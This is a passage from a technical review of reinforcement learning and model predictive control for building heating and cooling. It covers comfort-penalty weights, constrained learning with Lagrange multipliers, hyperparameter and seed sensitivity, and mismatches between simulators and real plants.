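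At a weight of 2, the energy use of SAC, DDPG and MPC differed by at most 2%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the weight and the way of imposing the comfort limits affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does. This conclusion holds only for energy use. At the same weight, SAC and DDPG left 13 to 14 K h of discomfort and MPC left 6.5 K h, although the SAC and DDPG results varied by about 6 K h between seeds.

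Part of the MPC's advantage came from better information. It estimated the hidden temperatures of the floor and walls, and it received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, which the learned controllers did not receive. The MPC gave the better trade-off in the two cold test periods, while SAC did better in the mildest one.

The study covers one building in one climate, with a plant that cannot cool. It used exact weather forecasts, fitted the MPC's model to the simulation the MPC then controlled, and tested no controller on a real heat pump. The values 0.05 and 0.4 are probably specific to this setup, but the shape of the curve should carry over to other buildings because it follows from how the penalty is calculated.

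### The same weight in other buildings

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether a weight carries over. They used the Smart Buildings Challenge, a 2026 competition in which a single controller runs simulated commercial buildings that its designers have not seen. The competition score combines comfort (60%), energy cost (20%) and carbon (20%). They compared two versions of their MPC that were identical except in how they handled comfort. One kept every zone's predicted temperature inside the comfort band as a strict limit, and the other added a penalty of w watts per degree outside it. The table compares the penalty version's score with the strict version's.

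| Weight (W per °C, per zone) | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | same | same |
| 10,000 | 0.2% better | 3.9% worse |
| 3,000 | 7.5% worse | 379% worse |
| 1,000 | 17 times the loss | 57 times the loss |

A designer who tuned the weight on the training buildings would have chosen 10,000. That weight was too low for the unseen buildings in Phoenix, where scores were 11.6% worse, and Minneapolis, where they were 4.9% worse. Scores were unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. The shadow price differs between buildings and climates, so a penalty is safe in an unknown building only if its weight is well above any shadow price that could occur there, which makes the penalty work like a strict limit.

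But a strict limit is not always better than a penalty. In the training scenarios, maintaining comfort cost about a quarter of the value the competition's score assigned to it. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a lower value on comfort, the penalty version won by up to 28% once that value fell below the cost. An owner who would accept a slightly cool lobby to save energy values comfort at less than its cost.

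Their MPC had a horizon of only one five-minute step, and fixed rules handled night setback and morning warm-up. The prices therefore omit most effects of heat stored in a building, and those effects are large in the Brussels house.

### Turning the weight into a limit

If the right weight is hard to find, an engineer can state the comfort requirement directly and let training find the weight. *Efficient HVAC Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and EnergyPlus* presents this approach as a way to avoid tuning reward functions.

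The problem can be written as a constrained Markov decision process. This has the usual states, actions and rewards, but at each step the plant or simulator also returns a constraint cost, c. In the Brussels study, c is the number of degrees outside the band, and the reward is only minus the energy. The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes the usual discounted sum of rewards while keeping J, the expected discounted sum of constraint costs, at or below a limit d.

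The most common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which serves as an adjustable comfort weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. A second critic network estimates J, the discomfort that the current policy will cause.
2. The actor network moves toward actions that score well on reward minus λ times discomfort.
3. The multiplier changes according to λ ← λ + η·(J − d), where η is a small step size, and stays between zero and a cap.

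The weight on comfort, λ, rises when the policy causes more discomfort than allowed and falls when it causes less. The rule works like the integral term of a feedback loop.

In the toy house, let the allowance be 1 °C and η be 0.002, and suppose the policy adapts fully after each change in λ. While the house is unheated, λ rises by 0.018 per update. After six updates it passes 0.1 and the policy switches to holding the limit. Discomfort is now zero, so λ falls by 0.002 per update until it drops below 0.1 and the heating stops again. The process settles into a cycle in which one update in ten leaves the house cold. Average discomfort over training is the allowed 1 °C, but the final policy either never heats or always holds the limit, depending on when training stops.

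Real policies adapt more slowly and the energy needed per degree varies, so the swings are smaller, but oscillation is a known weakness of the method. Liebeskind and colleagues point to variants that damp the multiplier as engineers damp a feedback loop.

The limit also applies to an average. An average deviation of 0.1 °C over two weeks adds up to 33.6 K h, and a policy could use all of it in a single day at 1.4 °C outside the band. An operator who needs the temperature to stay within limits every hour needs a different safeguard.

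### Why the multiplier ran to its cap

Liebeskind and colleagues added this mechanism to SAC and DDPG and set the allowance to zero because they wanted the band to hold at every step. Discomfort can't be negative, so with a zero allowance the update can never lower λ. It stops rising only if the policy causes no discomfort.

No policy could manage that, because some episodes started with the house already outside the band and the plant had no way to cool it. The estimated discomfort therefore stayed above zero, and λ climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. Similarly, the integral term of the heating loop in the first section kept growing overnight because nothing could reduce the error.

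Once the weight reached its cap, the "hard" limit was just a penalty with a weight of 100, so setting the cap amounted to choosing the weight. At that weight, one kelvin-hour of comfort violation counts as much as 400 kWh, about four days of the study's reference electricity use. The MPC's "hard" version also used a penalty, with a weight of 1,000, because no solution satisfied a strict limit. Raising the MPC's weight from 100 to 1,000 changed its energy use by only 0.7%.

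The results below are averages over the three test periods.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC with multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG with multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
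| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

The MPC used about 7% more energy with the hard limit than with a comfort weight of 2, and the learned controllers used about 30% more. Discomfort fell by a third for the MPC, by 43% for SAC and by 11% for DDPG. DDPG used about 120 kWh more per fortnight to cut discomfort by less than 2 K h, a reduction much smaller than the variation between seeds. Both learned controllers with a multiplier also used 11 to 13% more electricity than the conventional controller, though they kept the house far more comfortable.

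SAC at a weight of 100 used 3.10 kWh per square meter to reach 3.8 K h, while the MPC with the hard limit reached 4.3 K h with only 2.30, so the building does not need this much energy. This is probably because a learned policy cannot control the temperature as precisely as a controller that plans with a good model, and so keeps the house warmer than necessary when errors are penalized this heavily. The MPC's exact forecasts widen the gap, which would probably be smaller in a real house.

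A fixed weight of 100 also left less discomfort than a multiplier capped at 100, which may be due to the tuning. For the multiplier versions, the group chose hyperparameters that gave low energy use without more discomfort than the conventional controller. For the fixed-weight versions, it chose hyperparameters that did well on the sum of energy use and heavily weighted discomfort.

Engineers can spot this failure in the training log, where the multiplier stays at its cap while the estimated discomfort remains above the allowance. In the Brussels runs, that estimate ended between 1.8 and 5.3 for DDPG and between 15.5 and 20.1 for SAC. A published result for a "constrained" controller is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the cap, the final multiplier and the remaining constraint violation.

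A positive allowance would let the multiplier settle, but it changes the requirement from "never outside the band" to "outside it by no more than this much". Some owners may prefer an allowance, because kelvin-hours are easier to discuss than a weight. Liebeskind and colleagues cite work by Shi and Jones, who let the user set a kelvin-hour budget for an MPC and demonstrated it in the field.

### Other constrained learners

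Allowing a small amount of discomfort does not always stop the multiplier from rising. Chen and colleagues also trained PPO with a multiplier and allowed a little discomfort per step. Their multiplier kept rising, to 61 and 50 in two runs of three million steps, because discomfort fell below the allowance only in training rounds that happened to simulate an almost empty building.

In this case the rising multiplier helped. The competition's fixed comfort weight was about four times the shadow price, so it defined the right optimum, but PPO trained with that weight never learned to keep the zones within their bands. After three million steps, the fixed-weight version's comfort loss was 13 times that of the version with a multiplier, and its total loss was 1.7 times as high.

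Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak. All zones shared one reward per step, so a single cold zone barely changed it, and the growing multiplier amplified that weak signal. If they are right, the weight determines both which policy is best and how clearly a bad policy shows up in training. A weight that suits an MPC, which solves its problem directly, may therefore be too low for a learned controller in the same building.

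Even with the multiplier, PPO remained far behind MPC. On the competition's hidden buildings, where a lower score is better, PPO scored 0.059 with a fixed penalty and 0.035 with the multiplier, while the MPC with the strict limit scored 0.012.

Sanchez and Cai, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Building Demand Response* (2024), used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which has no gradually adjusted multiplier. At each update, CPO solves a small optimization problem to improve the reward as much as possible while keeping predicted discomfort within the allowance and limiting how much the policy changes. If no such update exists, it takes a step chosen only to reduce discomfort.

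The simulation covered one office zone of about 100 m² in summer, with electricity at 22 cents per kWh from noon to 6 pm and 8 cents otherwise. A good controller cools the office before noon and lets it warm up in the afternoon. With a low comfort penalty, ordinary learned controllers cut the bill by up to 36% compared with a controller that minimizes energy at each step, but they left the office uncomfortable. With a high penalty, they stayed within the comfort band but did not cool in advance, and saved less than 8%. CPO saved 22.7%, slightly more than an MPC with a perfect model, but only because it strayed slightly outside the comfort band.

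In their longer follow-up, *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) trained CPO with ten random seeds and a slightly different setup. The average saving was more modest, at about 12%, and the runs they present as the best and worst saved 20% and 11%. The table shows a month of operation, with their discomfort figures converted to kelvin-hours.

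| Controller | Saving on the bill | Discomfort (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC with a perfect model | 22.5% | 0 |
| PPO, penalty 0.1 | 25.9% | 30 |
| PPO, penalty 1 | 9.0% | 1.4 |
| PPO, penalty 10 | 8.4% | 0.1 |
| CPO, neural network | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| CPO, linear policy | 16.1% | 0.3 |

In the last row, linear functions replace the neural networks. They multiply each input by a number and add up the results. Training became steadier, probably because the heat flows in this simulated office are linear.

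Sanchez and Cai also tried ten penalties between 0.1 and 1. Penalties up to 0.4 saved more than CPO but caused at least 7.5 K h of discomfort, and none of the ten kept the office as comfortable as CPO did. In their office, the constraint therefore gave a better trade-off than any of these weights. In the Brussels house, where the group tuned each learned controller separately for every weight, the constraint mostly moved the controller along the same trade-off curve. Part of CPO's advantage may therefore be due to incomplete tuning of the penalty-based PPO.

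CPO still requires choosing a number, the discomfort allowance, in place of the weight. With an allowance of zero, training became unstable because CPO repeatedly failed to find an update that satisfied the limit, so it worked only on reducing discomfort and stopped lowering the bill. Allowances from 0.1 to 5 all worked acceptably, though higher ones led to more discomfort. The penalty method was more sensitive, since raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the saving by two-thirds.

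*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) formulates heating as a constrained problem and introduces a building simulator, I4B, because such training may need a lot of data. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, it uses a version of SAC with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches its limit. For example, if the allowance is 5 K h and the penalty is −ln(1 − J/5), where J is expected discomfort, the penalty is 0.2 at 1 K h, 1.6 at 4 K h and 4.6 at 4.95 K h.

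The barrier needs no multiplier that rises during training, and it penalizes the policy as discomfort approaches the limit. But the logarithm is undefined once discomfort exceeds the limit, as it usually does early in training, so a practical version has to switch to another formula there. Someone still has to choose how steep the barrier is.

### A weight that follows the weather

If the price of comfort changes with the weather, the weight can change too. Wang and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, multiply the comfort part of the reward by α and the energy part by 1 − α. In winter,

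α = 1 / (1 + e^(17.5 − D))

where D is the difference in degrees between the outdoor temperature and a reference indoor temperature. With people at home, the reference is 22.5 °C. At 10 °C outdoors α is 0.007, at 5 °C it is 0.5, and at 0 °C it is 0.993. The formula is therefore close to a switch, which puts nearly all the weight on energy in mild weather and nearly all of it on comfort in frost.

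Under an ordinary reward, a comfort weight α near zero would make "never heat" the best policy. Wang and colleagues avoid this by making the energy term depend on room temperature as well. The term is between 0 and 1 while the room is inside the comfort band, and between −1 and 0 outside it. When the room is too cold, using more heat reduces the penalty. Even with α at zero, a house that heats at full power and stays in the band scores 0, while a cold house with the heating off scores −1.

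The group tested the reward on the Brussels house during the two weeks around the year's highest heating load, and on a small office near Denver during the cooling season. Compared with a fixed α of 0.5, the varying weight used less energy in both buildings. It also reduced discomfort in the house, while comfort in the office was about the same. But 0.5 was the only fixed weight they tried, so the test does not show that a varying weight beats a well-chosen fixed one.

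The 17.5 in the formula is also a tuned number. In the house, setting it to 0 kept the weight on comfort almost all the time, which used more energy for the same comfort. Setting it to 35 saved energy but kept the temperature near the lower edge of the band, so it fell outside the band more often.

In summer the sign of the exponent reverses, so α is large when the outdoor temperature is close to the reference and small when it is far away. This works when the difference is due to cool weather, but D measures distance in either direction, so extreme heat also lowers the weight. With an indoor reference of 22.5 °C, α drops to 0.5 at 40 °C outdoors and to 0.007 at 45 °C. In a heat wave, only the energy part of the reward would still push the policy to keep the office within its band. The Denver test could not reveal this because it took place in October, with outdoor temperatures between about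 0 and a little over 25 °C.

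## Hyperparameters, random seeds and unstable training

Even with a well-chosen reward, the same algorithm can learn a good controller in one training run and a poor one in the next. The result depends partly on the random seed and the hyperparameters, which are the settings an engineer fixes before training. Several hyperparameters are set in control steps rather than hours, so their effect on a building changes with the length of the step.

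### The discount factor and the control step

With a 15-minute time step, a discount factor γ of 0.99 gives the controller a horizon of about a day, which includes both the cool night and the afternoon peak. With a 5-minute step, the same γ gives a horizon of only about 8 hours, which barely reaches from late evening to the next morning.

Suppose a controller can avoid a penalty of 2 units of reward at 6 am by giving up 1 unit at 10 pm to warm a concrete floor. Doing so raises the discounted return only if the penalty, discounted over eight hours, is still more than 1 unit.

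| γ | Step | Look-ahead | Worth at 10 pm of avoiding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15 min | 25 h | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 5 min | 8 h | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | 15 min | 12.5 h | 1.05 |
| 0.98 | 5 min | 4 h | 0.29 |
| 0.9967 | 5 min | 25 h | 1.46 |

An engineer who copies a discount factor γ of 0.99 from a study with 15-minute steps into a controller with 5-minute steps cuts the look-ahead to a third, and the resulting policy does not preheat the floor. To keep the same look-ahead, the engineer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one, which here gives 0.99^(1/3), or 0.9967.

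Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, used a discount factor of γ = 0.98 with a 15-minute step, so their controller looks ahead about 12 hours. Taboga and colleagues used the same discount factor with a 5-minute step, so theirs looks ahead about 4 hours.

A γ very close to 1 makes it harder for the critic to distinguish between actions. If the average reward is −1 per step, the action value Q is about −100 at γ = 0.99 and about −1,000 at 0.999. Opening a valve a little further for one step might change the total by only 0.2, so the critic has to tell −1,000.0 from −1,000.2. Errors also build up, because each estimate is trained toward a target that includes the critic's own estimate for the next step. A constant error in the targets can grow 50-fold at γ = 0.98 and 1,000-fold at 0.999.

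The length of the control step also has to be chosen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tried steps as short as five minutes in simulation. The shorter steps brought no substantial improvement, because a heated floor responds far more slowly than that, and they risked more compressor starts. The group settled on 30 minutes, which makes corrections slower. In the house where they later ran the controller, a valve relay that lost its Wi-Fi connection could stay in the wrong position until the next decision. Any comparison of step lengths also has to adjust the discount factor γ, because otherwise changing the step also changes how far ahead the controller looks.

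### Exploration and memory in a slow building

A learner has to try actions that it does not yet rate highly. The DQN that Guo and colleagues trained in simulation chose randomly on every step at first and on 30% of steps at the end. This method suits games better than buildings, because a random quarter-hour of extra heating barely changes a floor's temperature and the next random action may undo it. With 30% random actions, an eight-hour plan of 32 steps has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of running without interruption, so the learner rarely experiences the effects of steady preheating or precooling.

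For DDPG, the same group used noise that changes gradually. Each step removes about 15% of the current disturbance, so a disturbance in one direction lasts six or seven steps, or roughly 100 minutes with 15-minute steps. With 5-minute steps, the same setting would make it last about half an hour.

DQN, DDPG and SAC learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which each update draws a random sample. The buffer's size determines how much operating time it covers. Guo and colleagues kept 500,000 steps, about 14 years of operation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025) kept 35,000 real steps, about a year if the step was 15 minutes. If a simulator plays the seasons in order and the buffer holds only a few months, the winter data is gone by summer and the critic can lose what it learned about how the building behaves in the cold. Starting each training episode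 on a random day avoids this.

PPO does not keep past data for later updates. In the study by Taboga and colleagues, each PPO update used 56 hours of operation from each of 14 parallel simulations, made five passes over that data and then discarded it. An update on data from a warm spell can therefore pull the policy away from what it learned in a cold one.

### Why training swings

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. If it is too low, training may end before the policy is any good. If it is too high, each batch of data changes the critic's estimates by more than the small differences between actions that it needs to learn. Published values offer little guidance because they vary so widely. Guo and colleagues used 0.00001 for DQN, while the best settings that Liebeskind and colleagues found in the Brussels house went up to 0.003, which is 300 times as high.

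Slow temperature changes in buildings make one kind of training instability worse. A room at 22.0 °C and the same room 15 minutes later at 22.1 °C are almost identical inputs to a neural network, so raising the value estimate for the first also raises the estimate for the second. The second estimate is part of the training target for the first, so the target rises too, and both can keep rising. The usual remedy is to compute the targets with a target network, a copy that follows the trained network slowly. In the DDPG controller of Guo and colleagues, the copy moved 0.5% of the way toward the trained network at each update, so it lagged by about 200 updates.

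DQN also tends to overestimate the value of actions because it uses the highest of its estimates. If four actions are equally good and their estimates contain independent random errors, the highest estimate is too high by about one standard deviation of the error on average. With 48 actions, it is too high by about 2.2 standard deviations. SAC reduces this bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

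An actor network can also get stuck at a limit. In the Brussels study, the controller clips the actor's output to between −1 (compressor off) and 1 (full speed). If the output drifts to 1.5, a slightly lower output has the same effect on the house, so the critic provides no signal for lowering it. Liebeskind and colleagues added a penalty for outputs beyond the limits, which introduced two more hyperparameters, the size of the penalty and the margin before it applies.

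Network size appears to matter less. Guo and colleagues enlarged their network until performance stopped improving and kept two layers of 128 units. Taboga's and Liebeskind's groups both used two layers of 256 units.

### Forty-eight actions against three

Guo and colleagues compared DQN and DDPG on a simulated 60 m² office room with a chiller and an air handler. Both algorithms received the same six measurements and the same reward, which was based on energy, temperature and humidity. Each controlled the fan speed, the outdoor air damper and the chilled-water temperature. DQN needs a finite set of actions, so the group gave it the 48 combinations of four fan speeds, four damper positions and three water temperatures. DDPG output three continuous values. The group trained both on Berkeley weather from July 2023 and tested them on August weather.

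DQN's reward swung widely for the first 300 episodes. DQN then found a reasonable strategy, but it still hadn't found the best one after 500 episodes and about 17 hours of computing. DDPG found its best strategy in fewer than 40 episodes, which took a little over an hour. In August, DQN used 74% more energy than DDPG and let the humidity exceed the 60% limit for 17.4% of occupied time, against 6.5% for DDPG. Under DQN, the room also sometimes reached about 25 °C with a setpoint of 22.2 °C.

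The paper attributes much of this to the coarse list of actions, since DQN can open the damper to 47% or 73% but not to 60%. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DQN often held the chilled water at 5 °C even though 10 °C was on its list and DDPG kept the room comfortable with much warmer water. DQN probably had a better action available and had not learned its value. It chose randomly among 48 actions 30% of the time, so it tried any given action at random only about once in 160 steps, or 40 hours.

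The settings may also have put DQN at a disadvantage. Its learning rate was one fifth of the DDPG critic's, and the paper describes no systematic search for either algorithm. An earlier DQN from the same group, with only four actions, also needed 400 to 500 episodes to converge and did not converge consistently. The group lists this as one possible reason that controller failed on hot days in a real test room. The experiment therefore shows that one DDPG setup beat one DQN setup by a wide margin, but not how much a better-tuned DQN could have narrowed the gap.

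### Which algorithms are easier to train

*A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (Wang, Willes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how settings can determine which algorithm performs better. It tested DQN against Q-learning, an older method that stores its estimates in a table, in a simulated warehouse and a simulated data center. Both algorithms were trained for 50 episodes and evaluated on held-out weather. The baseline always chose the same setpoints.

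| Hot climate | Energy (kWh) | Time outside 18–27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, fixed setpoints | 154,233 | 0% |
| Data center, Q-learning | 143,545 | 26.5% |
| Data center, DQN | 149,544 | 7.0% |
| Warehouse, fixed setpoints | 28,429 | 4.6% |
| Warehouse, Q-learning | 24,621 | 36.2% |
| Warehouse, DQN | 25,639 | 10.9% |

The paper recommends DQN for its balance of energy and comfort, but saving 3% of a data center's energy is hardly a success if it spends 7% of its time outside the band. Q-learning may also have done badly because of its learning rate of 0.0001, at which a table entry needs about 7,000 visits to move halfway to its target.

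The group ran DQN with its software library's default settings. They varied the reward weight, the measurements the learner received and the width of the temperature bands in the Q-learning table. Narrowing the bands from about 5 °C to 2 °C increased Q-learning's time outside the comfort range from 36% to 52%. Narrower bands should be more precise, but they also mean more table entries and fewer visits to each. With only temperature and humidity readings, DQN left the warehouse outside the comfort range 6.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% with all 19 measurements. The group regards the smaller set as better, but DQN also used 5% more energy with it, so the extra inputs may just have shifted the policy's balance between comfort and energy use.

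*Experimental evaluation of model-free reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous HVAC control* (Biemann, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) compared four actor-critic algorithms in a simulated data center. All four used at least 10% less energy than the simulator's own controller and kept the hourly average temperature in range, though an hourly average can hide a short spike. SAC reached stable performance with a tenth of the data needed by on-policy methods such as PPO.

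Later work supports the finding on data more clearly than it supports any ranking of the finished controllers. Manjavacas and colleagues trained SAC, PPO, a PPO with memory and truncated quantile critics (TQC), a relative of SAC that discards its most optimistic estimates. In a simulated house with Stockholm weather, SAC and TQC learned fastest. But when the controller set only the heat pump's water temperature, PPO's final reward was −0.32 and SAC's was −0.31. When the controller also moved the valves, TQC scored −0.32, SAC −0.36 and PPO −0.38, with a spread of 0.5 to 0.6 around each average. The PPO with memory scored −0.59, although memory should help when no sensor measures the building's floor temperature. They chose TQC and later ran it in an occupied house near Madrid.

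The ranking of algorithms can also change with the inputs. In *Advanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control in Residential Buildings*, Demirel, Ekin and colleagues trained four algorithms with the same learning rate and batch size, which favors whichever algorithm happens to suit those values. When the inputs included the time of day and electricity prices, PPO scored 243, DDPG 241 and A2C, an older on-policy method, 142. When the group added the previous action to the inputs, A2C rose to 229 and DDPG fell to 186. SAC beat PPO in three of the eight setups and lost in the other five.

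A fixed set of hyperparameters can also suit one building and fail in another. Taboga and colleagues trained PPO separately on eight test buildings of each type, always with the same settings. In single-family houses with a constant target temperature and no energy term, PPO beat the conventional controller in all eight houses in one season and in none in the other. Its median squared temperature error was 9% of the conventional controller's in the season when it did better and 3.2 times as large in the other. The comparison favors the conventional controller, because they had tuned it automatically on the test buildings.

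### What a thorough search costs

Liebeskind and colleagues ran the most thorough search among these studies. They tuned SAC and DDPG separately at each of 13 comfort weights (the twelve on their main scale plus a weight of 100) and also tuned a version of each algorithm with a multiplier, for a total of 28 searches. Each search had 128 trials, and each trial trained three learners with different seeds, which makes 3,584 trials and 10,752 learners in all.

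An automatic tuner chose the first 20 settings in each search at random. It then used the results to estimate which ranges of settings gave good and bad scores, and drew new trials mostly from the good ranges. After 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, a trial continued only if it was in the better half of those evaluated so far. If half the trials stopped at each point, the search simulated about 2.2 billion steps, or 60,000 years of heating one house. The final training runs, with five seeds each, simulated about 4,800 years.

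The search was feasible because the group had rewritten the simulator to run 128 copies in parallel on a graphics processor, where a full training run took 10 to 13 minutes. At that speed, the search would take roughly two weeks on one graphics processor. On Guo and colleagues' workstation, 3,584 DQN training runs would take about seven years.

The best settings were spread across almost the entire ranges that the group searched.

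| Setting | Range searched | Best for SAC, by weight | Best for DDPG, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001–0.003 | 0.00018–0.0028 | 0.0005–0.003 |
| Discount factor | 0.97–0.999 | 0.97–0.995 | 0.97–0.999 |
| Batch size | 128–512 | 128–512 | 128–512 |
| Updates per step | 1/8–1 | 1/8–1 | 1/8–1 |
| Exploration noise | 0.01–0.4 | not used | 0.013–0.27 |

The discount factors correspond to look-aheads of 8 hours to about 10 days for the same house and heat pump. Each comfort weight may need its own settings, or many settings may work about equally well and the search picked among them by luck. The results do not show which is true, but either way an engineer cannot simply copy the best values to another building. The best learning rates for the two versions with a multiplier were 0.0029 and 0.003, at the top of the search range, so better values may lie above it.

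### Luck in the seed

The seed determines the network's initial weights, the exploration noise and often the order of the training weather. At a comfort weight of 2, Liebeskind and colleagues' five SAC runs used almost the same energy, with a standard deviation of about 1.5%. But their discomfort averaged 13 K h, with the spread of about 6 K h mentioned earlier. An engineer who trained once could easily have got a controller that produced 7 K h of discomfort or one that produced 19 K h, and could not have told which from the energy use.

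With a spread that large, five seeds are too few to distinguish SAC from DDPG. DDPG's average was little more than 1 K h higher, and the uncertainty in that difference is about 4 K h, three times as large.

Many papers report how one trained policy's results vary with the weather and other conditions, but not how different the policy would be if it were trained again. Manjavacas and colleagues ran each finished agent through ten episodes with different seeds, and Demirel and colleagues averaged over an evaluation set with 99% confidence intervals. Measuring the variation between trained policies requires a full training run for each seed.

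### Tuning on the test weather

Noise between seeds also distorts a hyperparameter search. Suppose 128 settings are equally good and discomfort has a standard deviation of 6 K h between seeds. The average of three seeds then has a standard deviation of about 3.5 K h, and the best of the 128 averages will look about 9 K h better than it is. Reporting that score would overstate the controller's performance. Tuning can also fit the settings to the weather used in the search, such as a mild fortnight in which a short look-ahead does no harm.

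Demirel and colleagues report in their abstract that the best learned controller beat a realistic MPC by 1%. A weakness of this comparison is that the controller was the best of 16 combinations of algorithm and inputs on the same evaluation data used to score the MPC. Only three of the 16 beat the MPC, and none did when the reward also counted electricity cost.

In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues first checked that their settings were sensible by training and scoring SAC and DDPG on the same two weeks in July. They state that this check cannot support claims about generalization. They then tested the agents on two-week periods in August, September, October and November, and both beat the building's normal schedule.

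Liebeskind and colleagues set aside ten 14-day periods before training, used five only for choosing hyperparameters and five only for the reported results, and drew the training episodes from other days. Engineers should also keep the test periods out of the decision about when to stop training. Guo and colleagues plotted their learning curves on the August test weather, and using such a curve to decide when to stop would mean tuning the controller on the test data.

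### Why the plant cannot do the search

A real building cannot replace the simulator for this tuning. Trying 128 settings for two weeks each would take almost five years, even with only one seed per setting, and each setting would face different weather. The trials would also affect one another. Manjavacas and colleagues point out that a heated floor stores heat supplied under the previous controller, so frequent switching biases the comparison and can make the residents uncomfortable.

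Field tests allow only a few revisions. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the official test began on February 13. The team replaced the building model and the agent on March 7 because the heat lamps gave off less heat than intended, then replaced the agent again on March 13 to help it generalize. The first agent had run for about three weeks and the second for six days, which was too short to compare them fairly. Engineers therefore have to choose hyperparameters in simulation, and the chosen values may suit the simulator better than the plant.

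### What reduces the risk

Engineers can make some choices without a hyperparameter search. They can base the look-ahead, in hours, on how long the building stores heat, then calculate the discount factor γ from the look-ahead and the control step. The same conversion from hours to control steps works for the exploration noise and the replay buffer. When a controller has several continuous setpoints, an algorithm that outputs continuous values avoids the long lists of actions that DQN struggled with.

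SAC and TQC are reasonable first choices when simulation is slow, because they need less data than PPO, but they still need tuning. Liebeskind and colleagues searched nine hyperparameters for SAC and eight for DDPG. A full grid with only three values for each of SAC's nine would take 19,683 runs, so an automatic tuner that stops weak trials early is more practical.

With a small computing budget, repeating a few sensible settings over several seeds is probably more useful than trying many settings once. The engineer can then choose the policy to install by its results on a separate validation period, including its worst days, and run it once on test weather not used in the choice. Reporting every seed's results and the number of settings tried lets a building owner judge how much of the result was luck.

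## Differences between the simulator and the real plant

Even the best of several well-tuned policies has learned about the building only from the simulator. The simulator's errors do more harm than their average size suggests, because training searches for the actions with the highest simulated reward. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a room stays cool with the fan almost off, low fan speeds earn high rewards and the policy learns to choose them.

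### How each mismatch misleads a policy

Suppose a simulated house stores 5 kWh of heat per degree, loses 0.2 kW for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and has a 10 kW heating system. On a 0 °C morning, it loses about 3.8 kW while warming from 17 to 21 °C. The remaining 6.2 kW takes about 3.2 hours to supply the 20 kWh needed, so a policy trained on this house starts heating shortly before 4 am to reach 21 °C by 7 am. If the real house stores 8 kWh per degree, it reaches only about 19.5 °C by then.

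An error in the simulated heat loss does less damage to temperature control, because the policy receives the measured room temperature and can correct for the error. Suppose the policy supplies the 4.2 kW that holds 21 °C in the simulator, plus 2 kW for each degree the room is below 21 °C. If the real house loses 30% more heat, the room settles about 0.6 °C below its target.

The same 30% error can reverse a decision about when to buy energy. The simulated house retains about 73% of its extra heat after eight hours, so delivering 1 kWh in the evening takes 1.38 kWh in the morning. The real house retains 66%, so it takes 1.52 kWh. If morning electricity costs 70% of the evening price, preheating costs 4% less than evening heating in the simulator but 6% more in the real house. The policy therefore preheats and spends more than it would by heating in the evening, although the room temperature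 looks fine.

Simulated equipment usually has fewer limitations than real equipment. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* simulates variable refrigerant flow systems, in which one outdoor unit serves several rooms. According to the paper, the model's performance curves omit manufacturers' limits on heating some rooms while cooling others. A policy trained there could learn to rely on a combination of heating and cooling that the real unit cannot deliver.

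Delays cause a different error. If the supply air takes 20 minutes to reach a new temperature and the controller acts every 15 minutes, its next measurement shows only part of the effect of its last action. A policy trained in a simulator that responds instantly will keep adjusting in the same direction and overshoot.

A zone model with a single temperature also can't represent a badly placed sensor. In a real room, the thermostat may be in the air stream from a supply vent. When the fan speeds up, the thermostat cools within minutes, and the policy cuts the cooling before the rest of the room has cooled. Sensor drift is harder to notice. If a sensor reads 1 °C low and the limit is 26 °C, the room can stay at 27 °C while the log shows no violation, so someone has to check the sensor against a second thermometer.

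Finally, the simulator carries out every command. In the plant, an operator may hold a valve by hand, a safety rule may change a setpoint, or the network may drop the command. If the policy takes its previous action as an input, that input should be the value the equipment received, not the one the policy sent.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* lists the mismatch between chosen actions and their execution among its main lessons from an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The learned controller chose an electrical power for the heat pump, but the heat pump could be controlled only through thermostat setpoints, so software had to translate one into the other. A large jump in the setpoint would have started the inefficient electric backup heater.

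### Assumptions that failed in a test building

Prakash, Touzani and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings*, examined three assumptions they had made. Their DDPG controller ran a single-zone building at FLEXLAB, a test facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with solar panels and a battery. Every 15 minutes, it set the supply air temperature, the airflow and the battery's charging or discharging rate. They had trained it on four years of simulated weather and operation, using EnergyPlus to model the building and Modelica to model the battery and solar panels.

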